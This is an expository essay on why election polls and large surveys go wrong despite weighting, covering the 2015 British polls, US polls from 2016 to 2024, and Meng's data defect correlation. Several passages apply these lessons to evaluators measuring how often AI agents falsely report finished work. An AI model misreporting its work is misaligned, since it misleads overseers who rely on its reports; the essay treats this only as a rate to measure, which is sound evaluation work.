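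Pollsters were also using some of the best weighting variables available. Most weighted by how people had voted in 2010 or by the party they identified with, which made the polls more precise. Sturgis and colleagues estimate an average *design effect* of 0.84 for the Conservative lead in the final polls, meaning that its variance was 84% of what a simple random sample of the same size would give. Without bias, a poll of 1,000 people would therefore have been as accurate as a simple random sample of about 1,190. But the polls were biased, so their estimates clustered more tightly around the wrong number. They missed the lead by 6.6 points, which is the typical error of a simple random sample of only about 150 voters.

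YouGov also made its daily figures more stable by drawing its campaign samples from people who had completed a political survey in January or February. Rivers and Wells think this probably made matters worse, because panel members with little interest in politics were less likely to have taken the earlier survey.

### Two visible faults in the samples

Once the inquiry had shown that the samples were at fault, one problem with them was easy to see. All the pollsters weighted by age band, but three online companies had also recorded exact ages. Among people aged 65 and over, their samples had far too many under 70 and too few over 75, and appeared to include nobody aged 90 or above.

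The shortage of the oldest people hardly affected the overall Conservative lead, though it looks like a textbook hidden cause. In the BES, the Conservatives led by 21 points among people over 74 and by 22 points among those just below that age. Rivers and Wells considered the missing over-70s more important, but by the figures in their own table, correcting the age mix within the over-65 band would have added only about half a point to YouGov's Conservative lead.

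The polls also included too many people who cared about politics. The only measure of engagement that all nine companies recorded was whether people said they had voted in 2010, and in nearly all the polls, too many people said they had. The excess was greatest among people aged 18 to 24, most of whom had been too young to vote in 2010.

YouGov's sample had too few voters who paid little attention to politics. Only 7% rated their attention at 3 or below on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 21% in the British Election Study (BES). Weighting by attention alone would have raised the Conservative lead by only 0.7 points, because people at both ends of the scale leaned toward Labour. But YouGov also had almost four times as many young voters who followed politics closely as it should have, and weighting by age and attention together would have raised the lead from 0.3 points to 2.5.

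Rivers and Wells describe this as correcting about two-thirds of the error, but they compare the change in the *lead* with the 3.7-point error in the Conservative *share*. The lead was more than six points too low, so the correction removes about a third of the error in the lead. Large differences remained even within the finer cells. Among voters aged 45 to 64 with a medium interest in politics, the Conservative lead was 4.6 points in YouGov's data and 27.8 in the BES.

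### What happens if interviewers call only once

Sturgis and colleagues also showed how easily a well-weighted sample can go wrong. They took the two academic surveys, which had got the lead about right, and kept only the people who answered at the first attempt. These people resemble a quota sample because they happened to be available and willing during a short period. The researchers then applied standard demographic weights, as a pollster would.

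In the BSA, the six-point Conservative lead became an eight-point Labour lead. In the BES, the Conservative lead shrank from seven points to between one and three. Adding people who had answered at the second attempt brought the BES close to its final figure and reduced the bias in the BSA, but did not remove it.

The questions, the interviewers and the weighting method were the same throughout, so the change came from who was in the sample. People who were easy to reach were more likely to vote Labour than hard-to-reach people of the same age, sex and region. The inquiry offers this as an illustration, not as evidence of what happened in the 2015 polls, whose respondents came from panels and telephone lists. For a test suite, the closest equivalent to a first-call respondent is a task that was easy to write or run.

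### Missing nonvoters

Jon Mellon and Chris Prosser, who worked on the British Election Study, gave the most specific explanation. They compared the study's face-to-face survey with its large internet panel, which had made much the same error as the polls. In *Why the polls got it wrong* (2015), they point to a difference in reported turnout, which was 73.3% in the face-to-face survey and 91.2% in the panel. People who don't vote also tend not to answer political surveys.

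It is not obvious why this should matter, because a poll tries to discard nonvoters anyway. Mellon and Prosser (2016), in *Missing Non-Voters and Misweighted Samples*, explain it with an imaginary country in which half the adults are young and half are old:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Do not vote | 50% | 20% |
| Vote Labour | 40% | 20% |
| Vote Conservative | 10% | 60% |

For every 100 young and 100 old adults, 130 people vote, and 70 of them vote Conservative. The Conservatives therefore win by 53.8% to 46.2%.

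Now suppose that no nonvoter answers the poll, and the pollster weights the sample so that half is young and half is old, like the adult population. The young respondents split 80% to 20% for Labour and the old ones 75% to 25% for the Conservatives. Averaging the two groups gives Labour 52.5% and the Conservatives 47.5%, so the poll has the wrong party ahead. Even if some nonvoters answer, but are only two-sevenths as likely to do so as voters, the same calculation gives an exact tie.

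The poll in this example is wrong because the pollster weighted a sample of voters to match the population of adults. The weights make young people half of the voters, when they are really 50 of every 130, or 38.5%. Nobody lies or changes their mind, and the sampled voters in each age group split between the parties as actual voters of that age do. Knowing exactly who will vote would not help, since everyone in the sample votes. This is why the inquiry could find that better turnout weights would have changed almost nothing, even though Mellon and Prosser's explanation is about turnout.

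An evaluator could make the same mistake when testing for false completion reports. Suppose the test suite contains only sessions in which the agent has a task to finish, but the weights come from the mix of languages in all sessions. If English sessions are more likely than other sessions to include such a task, the weights will give English too small a share.

Mellon and Prosser had evidence that this happened in 2015. In the face-to-face survey, the differences between the age mix of voters and that of the full sample added up to 14.4 points across age groups. In the internet panel they added up to only 3.9, because so few nonvoters had taken part. When they removed nonvoters from the face-to-face survey and weighted the remaining people to match the whole population, the survey's Conservative lead almost vanished. The Conservative lead in the internet panel grew substantially when they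 weighted its nonvoters up to their true proportion.

Most of this evidence comes from one YouGov online panel, but a telephone poll shows a similar pattern. In *BPC/MRS Enquiry into Election Polling 2015*, Mortimore, Baines and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the final poll by their company, Ipsos MORI, with nonvoters included in the total. The poll put Conservative voters at 24.7% of all adults, when the true figure was 22.4%. It put Labour voters at 24.1% instead of 18.5%, and nonvoters at 30.5% instead of 40.6%.

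So this poll had slightly too many Conservatives, far too many Labour voters and too few nonvoters. Mortimore and colleagues therefore object to the inquiry's statement that the pollsters' methods under-represented Conservative supporters. The Conservatives' share among voters was too low, but their share of Ipsos MORI's whole sample was not. The company could not tell how many of its missing nonvoters had never answered the telephone and how many had answered and said they would vote.

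### Why 2015 and not 2010?

Pollsters had used much the same methods in 2010, when they estimated the Conservative lead over Labour more accurately than at any election since 1979. If nonvoters were already missing from the samples then, the accuracy of the 2010 polls needs to be explained.

Mellon and Prosser argue that the polls made the same mistake in 2010, but it affected a different party's figures. They identified respondents who counted for too much because they belonged to groups with low turnout. In 2010 such respondents leaned strongly toward the Liberal Democrats, who were popular with students, and the polls overstated that party's share by about four points. By 2015 many people of this kind had moved to Labour, so the same error inflated Labour's share.

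The explanation has the advantage of accounting for two errors at once. Mellon and Prosser had first suspected that Labour supporters failed to turn out as promised, but dropped the idea when official records of who had voted did not support it. In the journal version, *Missing nonvoters and misweighted samples* (2017), they say only that the mechanism was probably "partially responsible" for the Liberal Democrat error.

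Mortimore and colleagues noticed a different change, a rise in the share of Labour supporters who told Ipsos MORI that they were certain to vote. It went from 74% in 2010 to 86% in 2015, while the share among Conservative supporters went from 85% to 84%. With the 2010 turnout pattern, the company's final 2015 poll would have shown the Conservatives ahead by 38% to 32%, very close to the result.

They suggest that two errors may have canceled out in 2010. The sample may already have had too many Labour voters, while Conservatives exaggerated their likelihood of voting more than Labour supporters did. If Labour supporters were exaggerating just as much by 2015, nothing would have offset the sampling bias, as in the earlier example of tool errors. But the 2010 turnout pattern comes from a correction to one company's poll, found after the result was known, and the inquiry saw no general sign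 that Labour supporters had overstated their turnout more than Conservatives.

A faulty method can therefore go unnoticed for years if its results are accurate. The polls had understated the Conservative lead at every election since 1987 except 2010. In 1997 their average error on the two main parties was 3.1 points, barely less than the 3.3 points of 2015, but they had correctly predicted a Labour landslide. Sturgis and colleagues note that "inquiries are not launched when the polls over-estimate a landslide."

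### Was there a missing variable?

In their inquiry into the polls, Sturgis and colleagues conclude that the samples contained too many Labour voters relative to Conservatives and that the weights did not correct this. They did not establish that adding one missing variable, such as interest in politics, would have fixed the polls, and they warn that the search for such a variable is "likely in our view to prove elusive".

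They give several reasons. If a variable predicted both who answers polls and how people vote, and had reliable population totals, pollsters would probably be using it already. A single cause is also less plausible than several causes that affect each other. Finally, how people vote might influence whether they respond. If Conservatives refuse interviews because they think voting is a private matter, the data are missing not at random, and there may be no other variable that explains the bias. The inquiry raises this possibility but has no evidence that it happened.

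YouGov's experience weakens the claim that pollsters would already be using a good variable. Its panel records included two questions about political interest, but it relied on newspaper readership instead when selecting its election samples. Readership had once been a reasonable proxy for political interest but was by then only weakly related to it. However, adding political interest together with age would have removed only about a third of the error in the lead, which is closer to what the inquiry would have predicted.

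Mellon and Prosser are more optimistic about weighting. They argue that pollsters could predict each respondent's probability of voting and then scale these probabilities so that the sample's expected turnout is realistic. This method uses only information available before the election, and it would have made the internet panel's estimate much more accurate, though not perfect. They agree with the inquiry that a properly representative sample would be better still, but such samples are slow and expensive.

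Of the inquiry's twelve recommendations, the fourth was for pollsters to recruit more representative people within their existing cells, and the fifth was to look for new quota and weighting variables. Sturgis and colleagues expected more from better sampling within cells. They suggest longer fieldwork, more repeat calls and a better mix of mobile and landline numbers for telephone polls, and more reminders and larger rewards for hard-to-recruit people for online polls. They also warn that weighting by a variable without a reliable population total could do more harm than good.

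Because of the cost, they did not ask all pollsters to switch to probability samples, but they recommended that public money pay for one such survey before the next election, which other pollsters could use as a benchmark. Most of their other recommendations concern disclosure, including publishing weighting targets, changes of method and proper margins of error. According to the British Polling Council's *How Have The Polls Changed Since 2015?*, most companies later changed how they estimated turnout, and many put more effort into weighting by turnout and political engagement. Some also tried harder to interview likely nonvoters.

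### Why did the polls agree with each other?

The error did more damage because the polls all agreed. A dozen companies with different panels and telephone lists seemed to confirm each other's results, so commentators trusted the predicted tie. The inquiry therefore looked for *herding*, in which pollsters' decisions make their published figures vary less than expected for their sample sizes.

Large polls vary less than small ones, and most companies increased their samples at the end of the campaign. To allow for this, Sturgis and colleagues took each poll's squared distance from the average lead at the time and multiplied it by the sample size. Simple random samples would give an average of about 0.67, and the pollsters' weighting should have reduced this to about 0.56. Early in the campaign the figure was 0.54, close to what was expected, but by the day before the election it had fallen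 to 0.28. At that level, polls of 2,000 people would typically be 1.2 points from the average, instead of the expected 1.7.

The drop is large, but there were few polls, and a trend like this could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27). The individual parties' shares did not converge in the same way. This doesn't rule out herding, because headlines focus on the lead, and a pollster who worries about standing out can publish a tie as either 33–33 or 35–35.

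The inquiry also checked whether changes of method had drawn the polls together. Five companies had changed their procedures during the campaign, but undoing those changes increased the variation between polls by less than 10%. It would have had to double to return to its early level. Sturgis and colleagues then weighted all nine final polls the same way, by sex, age, region and 2010 vote, and the results spread out, ranging from a four-point Labour lead to a two-point Conservative lead. But most of the differences between the companies' methods dated from before the campaign, so they can't explain why the polls converged during it. Each company may also have had good reasons to fit its weights to its own sample.

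The inquiry concluded that herding may have contributed to the agreement among the polls and that deliberate collusion was unlikely. Even pollsters trying to produce their best estimate may trust an adjustment more when its result looks plausible. Copying the average could not have created the bias by itself, since the average of unbiased polls would have been right, but adjusting results toward a tie could have, because the election was not a tie.

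Whatever the cause, the agreement was poor evidence that the polls were right, because companies that recruit similar people and weight them in similar ways will make similar mistakes. Survation's six-point Conservative lead would have broken the consensus if the company had published it in time. Sturgis and colleagues recommended that pollsters register each poll's planned sample size, quotas and weighting targets before the first interview, so that others could later check whether a company had withheld a result or changed its method after seeing the numbers.

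## Did better weighting variables fix later polls?

The 2015 inquiry doubted that pollsters would find one missing variable that explained their error. In the United States, education soon seemed likely to be that variable, because it predicted the vote well in the 2016 presidential election and many state polls had not weighted by it. By 2020 nearly all of them did, yet the polls overstated support for the Democrats by more than in 2016. By 2024 many pollsters also weighted by people's votes at the previous election, and the polls still overstated Democratic support, but by less.

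The American Association for Public Opinion Research appointed a task force to examine each of these elections. The most recent report, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues), recalculated the polling errors for all three elections using polls from the last two weeks of each campaign. The figures are errors in the gap between the two main parties, in percentage points.

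| | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of error, all contests | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Overstatement of Democrats, all contests | 3.1 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Overstatement, national presidential polls | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Overstatement, state presidential polls | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

The overstatement matters most here, because weighting is supposed to remove errors that all go the same way.

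### Why education mattered in 2016 and not in 2012

National polls in 2016 had Hillary Clinton about three points ahead, close to the two points by which she won the popular vote. But state polls had her narrowly ahead in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Donald Trump won all three.

Education was a useful weighting variable in 2016 because people with more education are more likely to answer surveys and were also more likely to vote for Clinton. Yet *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) found that only 18% of the final polls in Michigan and 27% of those in Wisconsin had weighted by education, compared with 52% of national polls. (Pollsters who wouldn't disclose their methods were counted as not having done so.) Many state pollsters drew their samples from official voter lists, which record age, sex and voting history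 but not education, so they weighted by what the records contained, as evaluators do with usage logs.

Two universities recalculated their poll results after adding education to the weighting. The University of New Hampshire had put Clinton 11 points ahead in a state she won by 0.4, and the new weights produced a tie. Michigan State University had put her 17 points ahead in a state she lost by 0.2, and the new weights cut the lead to 10. Most of the Michigan interviews took place before mid-October, so a late shift toward Trump may account for some of the remaining error.

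The New Hampshire pollsters had a reason for leaving education out. Their director, Andrew Smith, told the task force that it had made no difference in earlier elections and that he preferred to use as few weights as possible. Kennedy and colleagues explain why it could suddenly matter. In 2012 the least and the most educated voters had both strongly favored Barack Obama, while those in between split about evenly. In 2016 support for the Democrat rose steadily with education. An invented example shows what that does to a poll with too many postgraduates:

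| | Share of voters | Share of poll | Democratic lead, 2012 pattern | Democratic lead, 2016 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 30% | 20% | +10 | −10 |
| Some college or a bachelor's degree | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Postgraduate | 20% | 30% | +10 | +20 |
| **True lead** | | | **+5** | **+1** |
| **Lead in the unweighted poll** | | | **+5** | **+4** |

In both elections, the sample has too many postgraduates and too few people with little education. Under the 2012 pattern the two groups vote alike, so the imbalance does no harm, but under the 2016 pattern it adds three points to the Democratic lead. A pollster who tested education as a weighting variable on the 2012 results would have found it useless.

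Even in 2016, the failure to weight by education did not explain all of the polling error. Five companies polled the same seven contests with volunteer online samples, and the two that didn't weight by education were about as accurate as the three that did. Late decisions also contributed to the error. About 13% of Wisconsin's voters decided in the final week, and they favored Trump by nearly 30 points. No weighting of earlier interviews could have captured that change.

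Weighting could also make a poll less accurate. In Florida, CNN's raw sample of registered voters matched the actual margin almost exactly. CNN's adjustments for demographics and likely turnout raised the share of Black voters from 10% to 14% and moved the result several points toward Clinton. Kennedy and colleagues note that the same adjustment would probably have helped in a year with higher Democratic turnout.

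### A larger error with education included

The 2018 midterms looked encouraging, since the polls overstated the Democrats by only 0.1 points on average. In *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022) could identify the weighting variables of 317 state presidential polls from the last two weeks of the 2020 campaign, and 292 of them (92%) accounted for education. The national polls that year still had their largest average error in 40 years.

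The task force ruled out several explanations. Few voters decided late. Trump's supporters don't seem to have hidden their views, because the polls overstated Democrats by even more in races for senator and governor, where Trump was not a candidate. Official voting records for respondents in one set of polls showed that Trump and Joe Biden supporters were about equally likely to vote after saying they would.

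To look for the remaining cause, Clinton and colleagues reweighted 19 telephone polls to match the actual result by type of county and method of voting, then checked which groups had grown or shrunk. The mix of age, race, sex and education hardly changed. In a Pennsylvania poll, however, the share of Democrats fell from 40% to 38% and the share of Republicans rose from 37% to 39%. The polls may therefore have interviewed too few Republicans, which weighting by party could correct.

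That conclusion doesn't follow, and the task force describes a case that shows why. For example, suppose a poll matches the electorate's party shares of 40% Democrats, 40% Republicans and 20% independents. In both the poll and the electorate, 95% of Democrats and 95% of Republicans support their own party's candidate. Independents favor Trump by 60% to 40%, but those willing to answer polls favor Biden by 60% to 40%. The poll then has Biden ahead by 52% to 48%, when Trump is ahead by the same margin.

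Reweighting the poll to match the election result means counting each Biden supporter for less and each Trump supporter for more. The share of Democrats then falls to 37.2%, the share of Republicans rises to 43.0%, and the share of independents barely changes, at 19.7%. These shifts suggest that the poll included too many Democrats and too few Republicans, but the pollster had interviewed the right number of each, and independents caused the entire error. The method finds the characteristic most closely related to the vote among people who answered, which may not be the one that distinguishes them from people who didn't.

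The polls' data on past votes also suggest that wrong group sizes were not the only problem. In a Wisconsin poll, the weighted respondents had favored Trump by 3 points in 2016, close to his actual lead of 1. The poll would have matched the 2020 result only if they had favored him by 12. One explanation is that Trump's 2016 voters who answered polls were more willing to switch to Biden than those who didn't answer, which would be a failure of within-cell representativeness. Another is that Trump's 2016 voters turned out in greater numbers in 2020 than Hillary Clinton's did, in which case the 2016 result was the wrong target for weighting. Clinton and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations because nobody knows how the people who refused to answer voted.

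The task force also thought that errors in the share of new voters and in their preferences could account for much of the miss. In the Michigan poll it examined, though, these two errors pushed in opposite directions. Of its respondents, 14% said they had not voted in 2016, while two estimates from voter records put the true share at 27% and 34%. New voters in the poll favored Biden by 39 points, compared with 18 points in a rough calculation from the vote totals. They therefore contributed about 5.5 points to his lead in the poll (14% of 39) and would have contributed between 4.9 and 6.1 points by the other estimates, so they don't explain the error there.

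The 46 state polls in 2020 that weighted by party and the 22 that weighted by 2016 vote were no more accurate, on average, than the 249 that did neither. The comparison is crude, since the pollsters who used these extra weights may have done worse without them. But it doesn't support the idea that party was the missing variable.

### Past vote as a proxy

Many pollsters started weighting by past vote anyway, and there is a good argument for it. Most people vote for the same party at consecutive elections. If one party's supporters have become less willing to answer surveys, the sample will contain too few people who voted for that party last time, whether the cause is distrust of the media, lack of time or something nobody has thought of. Weighting by past vote can correct the shortage even if pollsters don't know its cause.

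Pasek and colleagues tested this on raw data that pollsters shared from the 2024 campaign. In the samples that recorded 2020 vote, the unweighted responses overstated the Democratic margin by 9.9 points on average. Demographic weights reduced this error to 5.1 points, and adding 2020 vote removed about a third of the remainder, leaving about 3.4 points. The pollsters' own weights, which used various mixtures of variables, left 4.3 points.

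Those gains depend on people reporting their past votes correctly. Suppose the winner of the last election got 52% and the loser 48%, everyone will vote the same way again, and a pollster has drawn a perfect sample. If 4 of every 48 people who backed the loser now say they backed the winner, the winner appears to have 56% of past votes in the sample. Weighting that figure back down to 52% reduces the winner's estimated current support to 48.3%, which wrongly puts the loser ahead.

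Even if respondents remember their past votes perfectly, weighting by past vote matches the sample to the last electorate. Some of those voters have died or will stay home, and new voters have no past vote to weight by. In 2024, turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in those that had backed Biden, while most polls assumed an electorate distributed much as before. Weighting by past vote also can't help if people who answer surveys are less loyal to their party than people who don't, as may have happened in 2020.

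The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, began weighting by past presidential vote in June 2025. In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote*, its staff give three reasons for the timing:

- Their surveys had understated support for Trump again in 2024, although they already weighted by party.
- States had just finished updating their records of who voted in 2024, so Pew could check which members of its panel had really done so.
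- New research in May 2025 found that past-vote weighting improved accuracy or at least did no harm, whereas earlier work had suggested that it might do harm.

Pew can avoid much of the memory problem because it asks most panel members how they voted immediately after the election. Adding past vote to the weights made little difference to its results, as one might expect when weighting by party had already made most of the correction. Of 184 estimates from two surveys, 182 moved by one point or less.

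Pew's staff don't consider weighting by past vote a permanent solution. They argue that a weighting adjustment works best against a consistent pattern of nonresponse, and that such a pattern first appeared in 2016. Before then, American polls erred toward either party about equally often. If the direction of errors becomes random again, they say, pollsters may be able to drop the adjustment.

### What improved in 2024

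In 2024, state polls of the presidential race missed the margin by 3.0 points on average, their smallest error in a presidential year since 1944. The task force could not attribute the improvement to any one method. Some polls that did not use past vote were about as accurate as those that did. How pollsters found their respondents and whether they interviewed them by telephone or online had little consistent relationship with accuracy. Polls that weighted by party did slightly better, as did those with detailed models of turnout, but the same companies often did both, so the two effects are hard to separate.

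Republican-affiliated companies also had somewhat smaller errors. Pasek and colleagues suspect that these companies publish results favorable to Republicans in most years, which makes them look accurate when other polls overstate Democrats. In 2022, when polls did not overstate Democrats, the advantage disappeared. Similarly, a weighting variable that moves results toward Republicans will look good in any year when polls overstate Democrats, even if it is unrelated to the cause of the error.

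Three groups remained hard to measure:

- **Republicans in Republican areas.** Polls included too few of them relative to Democrats in the same counties.
- **Hispanic voters.** Polls correctly detected a move toward Trump but underestimated its size.
- **People who had not voted in 2020.** Polls detected that they leaned Republican but underestimated their share of the electorate.

The polls also agreed with each other more closely. In swing states, a poll's typical distance from its state's average fell from 3.3 points in 2020 to 2.3. Tests for herding found no sign that companies had adjusted their results to match earlier polls. When the task force applied the same demographic and past-vote weights to the raw samples, the results varied about as little as the published ones, so common weights can produce agreement without copying.

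The polls agreed much less about which groups supported each candidate. Some had Kamala Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points and others had her losing them, even though their overall margins were similar. This is a reason not to trust a test suite's rate in each stratum just because its overall rate is accurate.

### Better variables or better algorithms?

Pollsters might instead have had adequate variables but used them too crudely. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) examined this possibility for online surveys of volunteers by comparing raking with two more elaborate techniques, propensity weighting and matching. Propensity weighting estimates each person's chance of being in the sample and gives more weight to those with a lower chance. Matching selects respondents who resemble the members of a more representative sample.

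Researchers at the Pew Research Center judged each technique by how much bias it removed on 24 questions that had benchmarks from high-quality surveys, on subjects such as political engagement, technology use and personal finances. They concluded that accuracy depended heavily on the choice of variables and little on the choice of statistical method. Demographic variables alone are often not enough. Pew cites two earlier studies of volunteer samples in which weighting by demographics often barely reduced bias and sometimes increased it.

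The result makes sense, because no algorithm can balance a sample on a characteristic it has no data about. The 2016 polls suggest that splitting a variable already in use into finer categories adds little. When Kennedy and colleagues reweighted four national polls with five categories of education instead of three, the estimates moved by less than 0.4 points on average and did not consistently improve. But a study like Pew's can rank variables only by how well they worked on particular questions at a particular time. In 2012, such a study would have ranked education low for predicting the presidential vote.

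### Britain in 2024

Most British pollsters changed their methods after their errors in 2015, but at the 2024 general election most of them overstated Labour's share again. It was the largest overstatement of Labour since 1979, according to *Polling Lessons from 2024*, the British Polling Council's summary of a May 2025 meeting at which pollsters reviewed their performance.

The pollsters discussed many possible causes but had not settled on one. The possibilities included falling response rates, the pollsters' treatment of people who were undecided or refused to say how they would vote, and the weights for education, ethnicity and people aged 75 and over, a group that was already too small in the 2015 samples. The pollsters were waiting for the British Election Study's survey of a random sample to learn whether people who answer polls vote differently from similar people who don't. The same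 kind of evidence had exposed the faults of the 2015 polls.

### After a variable has been found

Evaluators who discover a cause of false completion reports will face the same problem with the next model. Suppose they learn that tool errors explain most of one agent's false reports, and they add tool errors to their strata. If the developers then train the next agent to handle broken tools, its remaining false reports may come mainly from vague instructions or very long sessions, and the evaluators would be weighting by a variable that no longer matters much. A feature that made no difference to one model's behavior can also matter for its successor, as education did in polling.

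For a test suite, the rough equivalent of past vote is whether the previous model misreported its work on the same task. This might capture several unknown causes at once if the new model tends to fail where the old one did. It would also share past vote's weaknesses, since the new model may fail on different tasks, and people may give it kinds of work they never gave the old one, so there would be no earlier result to use.

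Evaluators can at least record features of each session before they know which ones matter. The University of New Hampshire could work out what had gone wrong in 2016 because it had asked respondents about education, though it hadn't weighted by their answers. In Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, about half the companies that polled by automated phone call apparently hadn't asked about education, so they couldn't have made the same correction even after the election.

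## How much error can an unmeasured cause produce?

Evaluators will often have to report a rate before they know which causes their weights have missed. They can still work out how large the error might be, because it depends on only three quantities. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that for any sample from a finite population, random or not,

$$\bar Y_n - \bar Y_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

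The left-hand side is the error, the sample rate minus the population rate. On the right, $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a behavior with true rate $p$. The remaining term, $\rho$, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and showing the behavior. Meng calls it the *data defect correlation*.

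To prove the formula, let $R$ be 1 for cases in the sample and 0 for the rest. The sample rate is the population average of $RY$ divided by the average of $R$, which is $f$. Subtracting the population average of $Y$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $Y$, divided by $f$. The covariance is the correlation of $R$ and $Y$ times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing by $f$ gives the formula, which holds however the cases got into the sample.

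### A correlation of one in a thousand

Suppose evaluators test 10,000 conversations out of 100 million, the true rate of false completion reports is 4.5%, and $\rho$ is −0.001. The middle term is then about 100 and $\sigma$ is 0.207, so the error is −0.001 × 100 × 0.207, or −2.1 percentage points. The evaluators would report a rate of about 2.4%.

Meng's formula also gives the effective sample size. The squared error of a random sample of $m$ cases averages about $\sigma^2/m$, and setting this equal to the squared error from the formula gives

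$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.0001}{0.000001} = 100$$

So for estimating this rate, the 10,000 conversations are worth about 100 random ones.

Because the sample is such a small part of the population, the correlation can't be much stronger than −0.001. Even if the 10,000 conversations contained no false reports at all, it would be only −0.0022. A correlation of −0.001 means that a conversation with a false report was about half as likely to enter the sample as one without. Selection of that strength is plausible. It was stronger in the earlier example of tool errors, where sessions with a false report were about a third as likely to enter the suite as other sessions.

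Evaluators can't estimate $\rho$ from the sample because every case in it has $R = 1$. They can calculate it only after learning the true rate some other way, as pollsters do after an election.

### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

If the evaluators collect more conversations in the same way, false reports will still be half as likely to enter, and the estimate will stay near 2.4%. Only the interval changes:

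| Conversations tested | 95% interval | Contains the true 4.5%? | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% to 7.6% | Yes | 64 |
| 1,000 | 1.6% to 3.6% | No | 95 |
| 10,000 | 2.1% to 2.7% | No | 99 |
| 100,000 | 2.3% to 2.5% | No | 100 |

The smallest sample gives the most honest interval. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

A larger sample doesn't shrink the error if false reports remain half as likely to enter, because $\rho$ grows in magnitude as $f$ increases. At 100,000 conversations, $\rho$ is −0.0032 rather than −0.001, which exactly cancels the reduction in error that the larger $f$ would otherwise produce.

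Even data from a very large share of the population may not give an accurate estimate. If a company can read only 50 million of its 100 million conversations, and the rate of false reports is 3.5% in those and 5.5% in the rest, its estimate will be one percentage point below the overall rate of 4.5%. A random sample of about 430 conversations would estimate the overall rate about as accurately.

The formula covers only items drawn from a real population. An invented task was never one of the 100 million conversations, so the correlation can't include it. If evaluators ever learn the rate in use, they can still compare it with the rate on invented tasks, but they can't attribute the difference to which conversations entered the suite. Meng also requires that the recorded outcomes be correct. If a grader misses half of the false reports, the measured rate will be too low even in a perfect random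 sample.

### Vaccine surveys in 2021

In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) had a rare chance to calculate $\rho$, because three surveys were asking American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses.

| Survey | Typical size | How it found people | Error, mid-May 2021 |
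|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to a random sample of households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by mail from random addresses | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10. Its 95% intervals were too narrow to see on a graph. The Axios-Ipsos intervals were much wider, and 10 of 11 contained the CDC's figure.

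Better weighting would have helped the Facebook survey, which didn't weight by education and had too few people without a college degree. But the Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, much as the Facebook survey had done. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Most of the difference between the two surveys therefore came from something other than the weighting, and Bradley and colleagues stress how carefully Axios-Ipsos recruited its panel.

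Small surveys can be just as biased as large ones. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared vaccination rates from 34 German surveys with the official rate for people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-nine of the surveys differed significantly from the official rate, and the median error was 9.8 points.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Facebook survey, which they helped run, against an early draft of the paper. They had designed it to detect changes and compare places, not to estimate national rates. They calculate that on 27 March 2021 it ranked the states by vaccination rate about as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have, and by summer about as well as one of 15,000 to 20,000. They also point out that $\rho$ can rise as more people get vaccinated, even if everyone's willingness to respond stays the same. And since people may misreport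 whether they are vaccinated, a value of $\rho$ calculated from the total error may reflect wrong answers as well as biased selection.

Bradley and colleagues acknowledge these last two points in the final version of their paper. They answer the claim about detecting changes by showing that both large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

In AI evaluation, a suite with an effective sample size of 10 for estimating a rate can still be useful for comparing models. If it understates the rate of false reports by two percentage points for every model, it will still rank the models correctly. But the comparison will be misleading if one model has improved only on the kinds of tasks the suite contains.

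### The 2024 presidential election

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied Meng's formula to the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of 60,000 American adults. The survey draws a random set of adults from census data, then finds a similar person for each in YouGov's online panel, which is much like filling very detailed quotas.

State samples ranged from 85 people in Vermont to 4,222 in Texas. For estimating Donald Trump's share of the vote, they were worth between 12 and 22 random respondents (27 in West Virginia, according to the paper's appendix). Texas had about fifty times as many respondents as Vermont, but its sample was worth 19 random respondents to Vermont's 12. All these figures correspond to the same correlation of about −0.0044, the average across states, so they aren't independent findings. They differ only because the survey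 reached a slightly different fraction of voters in each state.

These figures also overstate how badly the survey chose its respondents. Chooi compared the votes cast with unweighted matched samples of all respondents, including people who didn't intend to vote, so part of the error reflects turnout. Limiting the samples to likely voters weakened the correlation to −0.0030 and reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 11. The survey's published weights shrink the error further, but they use the election result, so they can't show how well a weighted poll would have done before the election.

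Chooi calculates that the survey would have needed about 130,000 respondents in Pennsylvania, instead of 2,503, to match a random sample of 1,000. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that $\rho$ stays the same as the sample grows. If Trump's voters remained equally under-represented among the new respondents, the error would not shrink.

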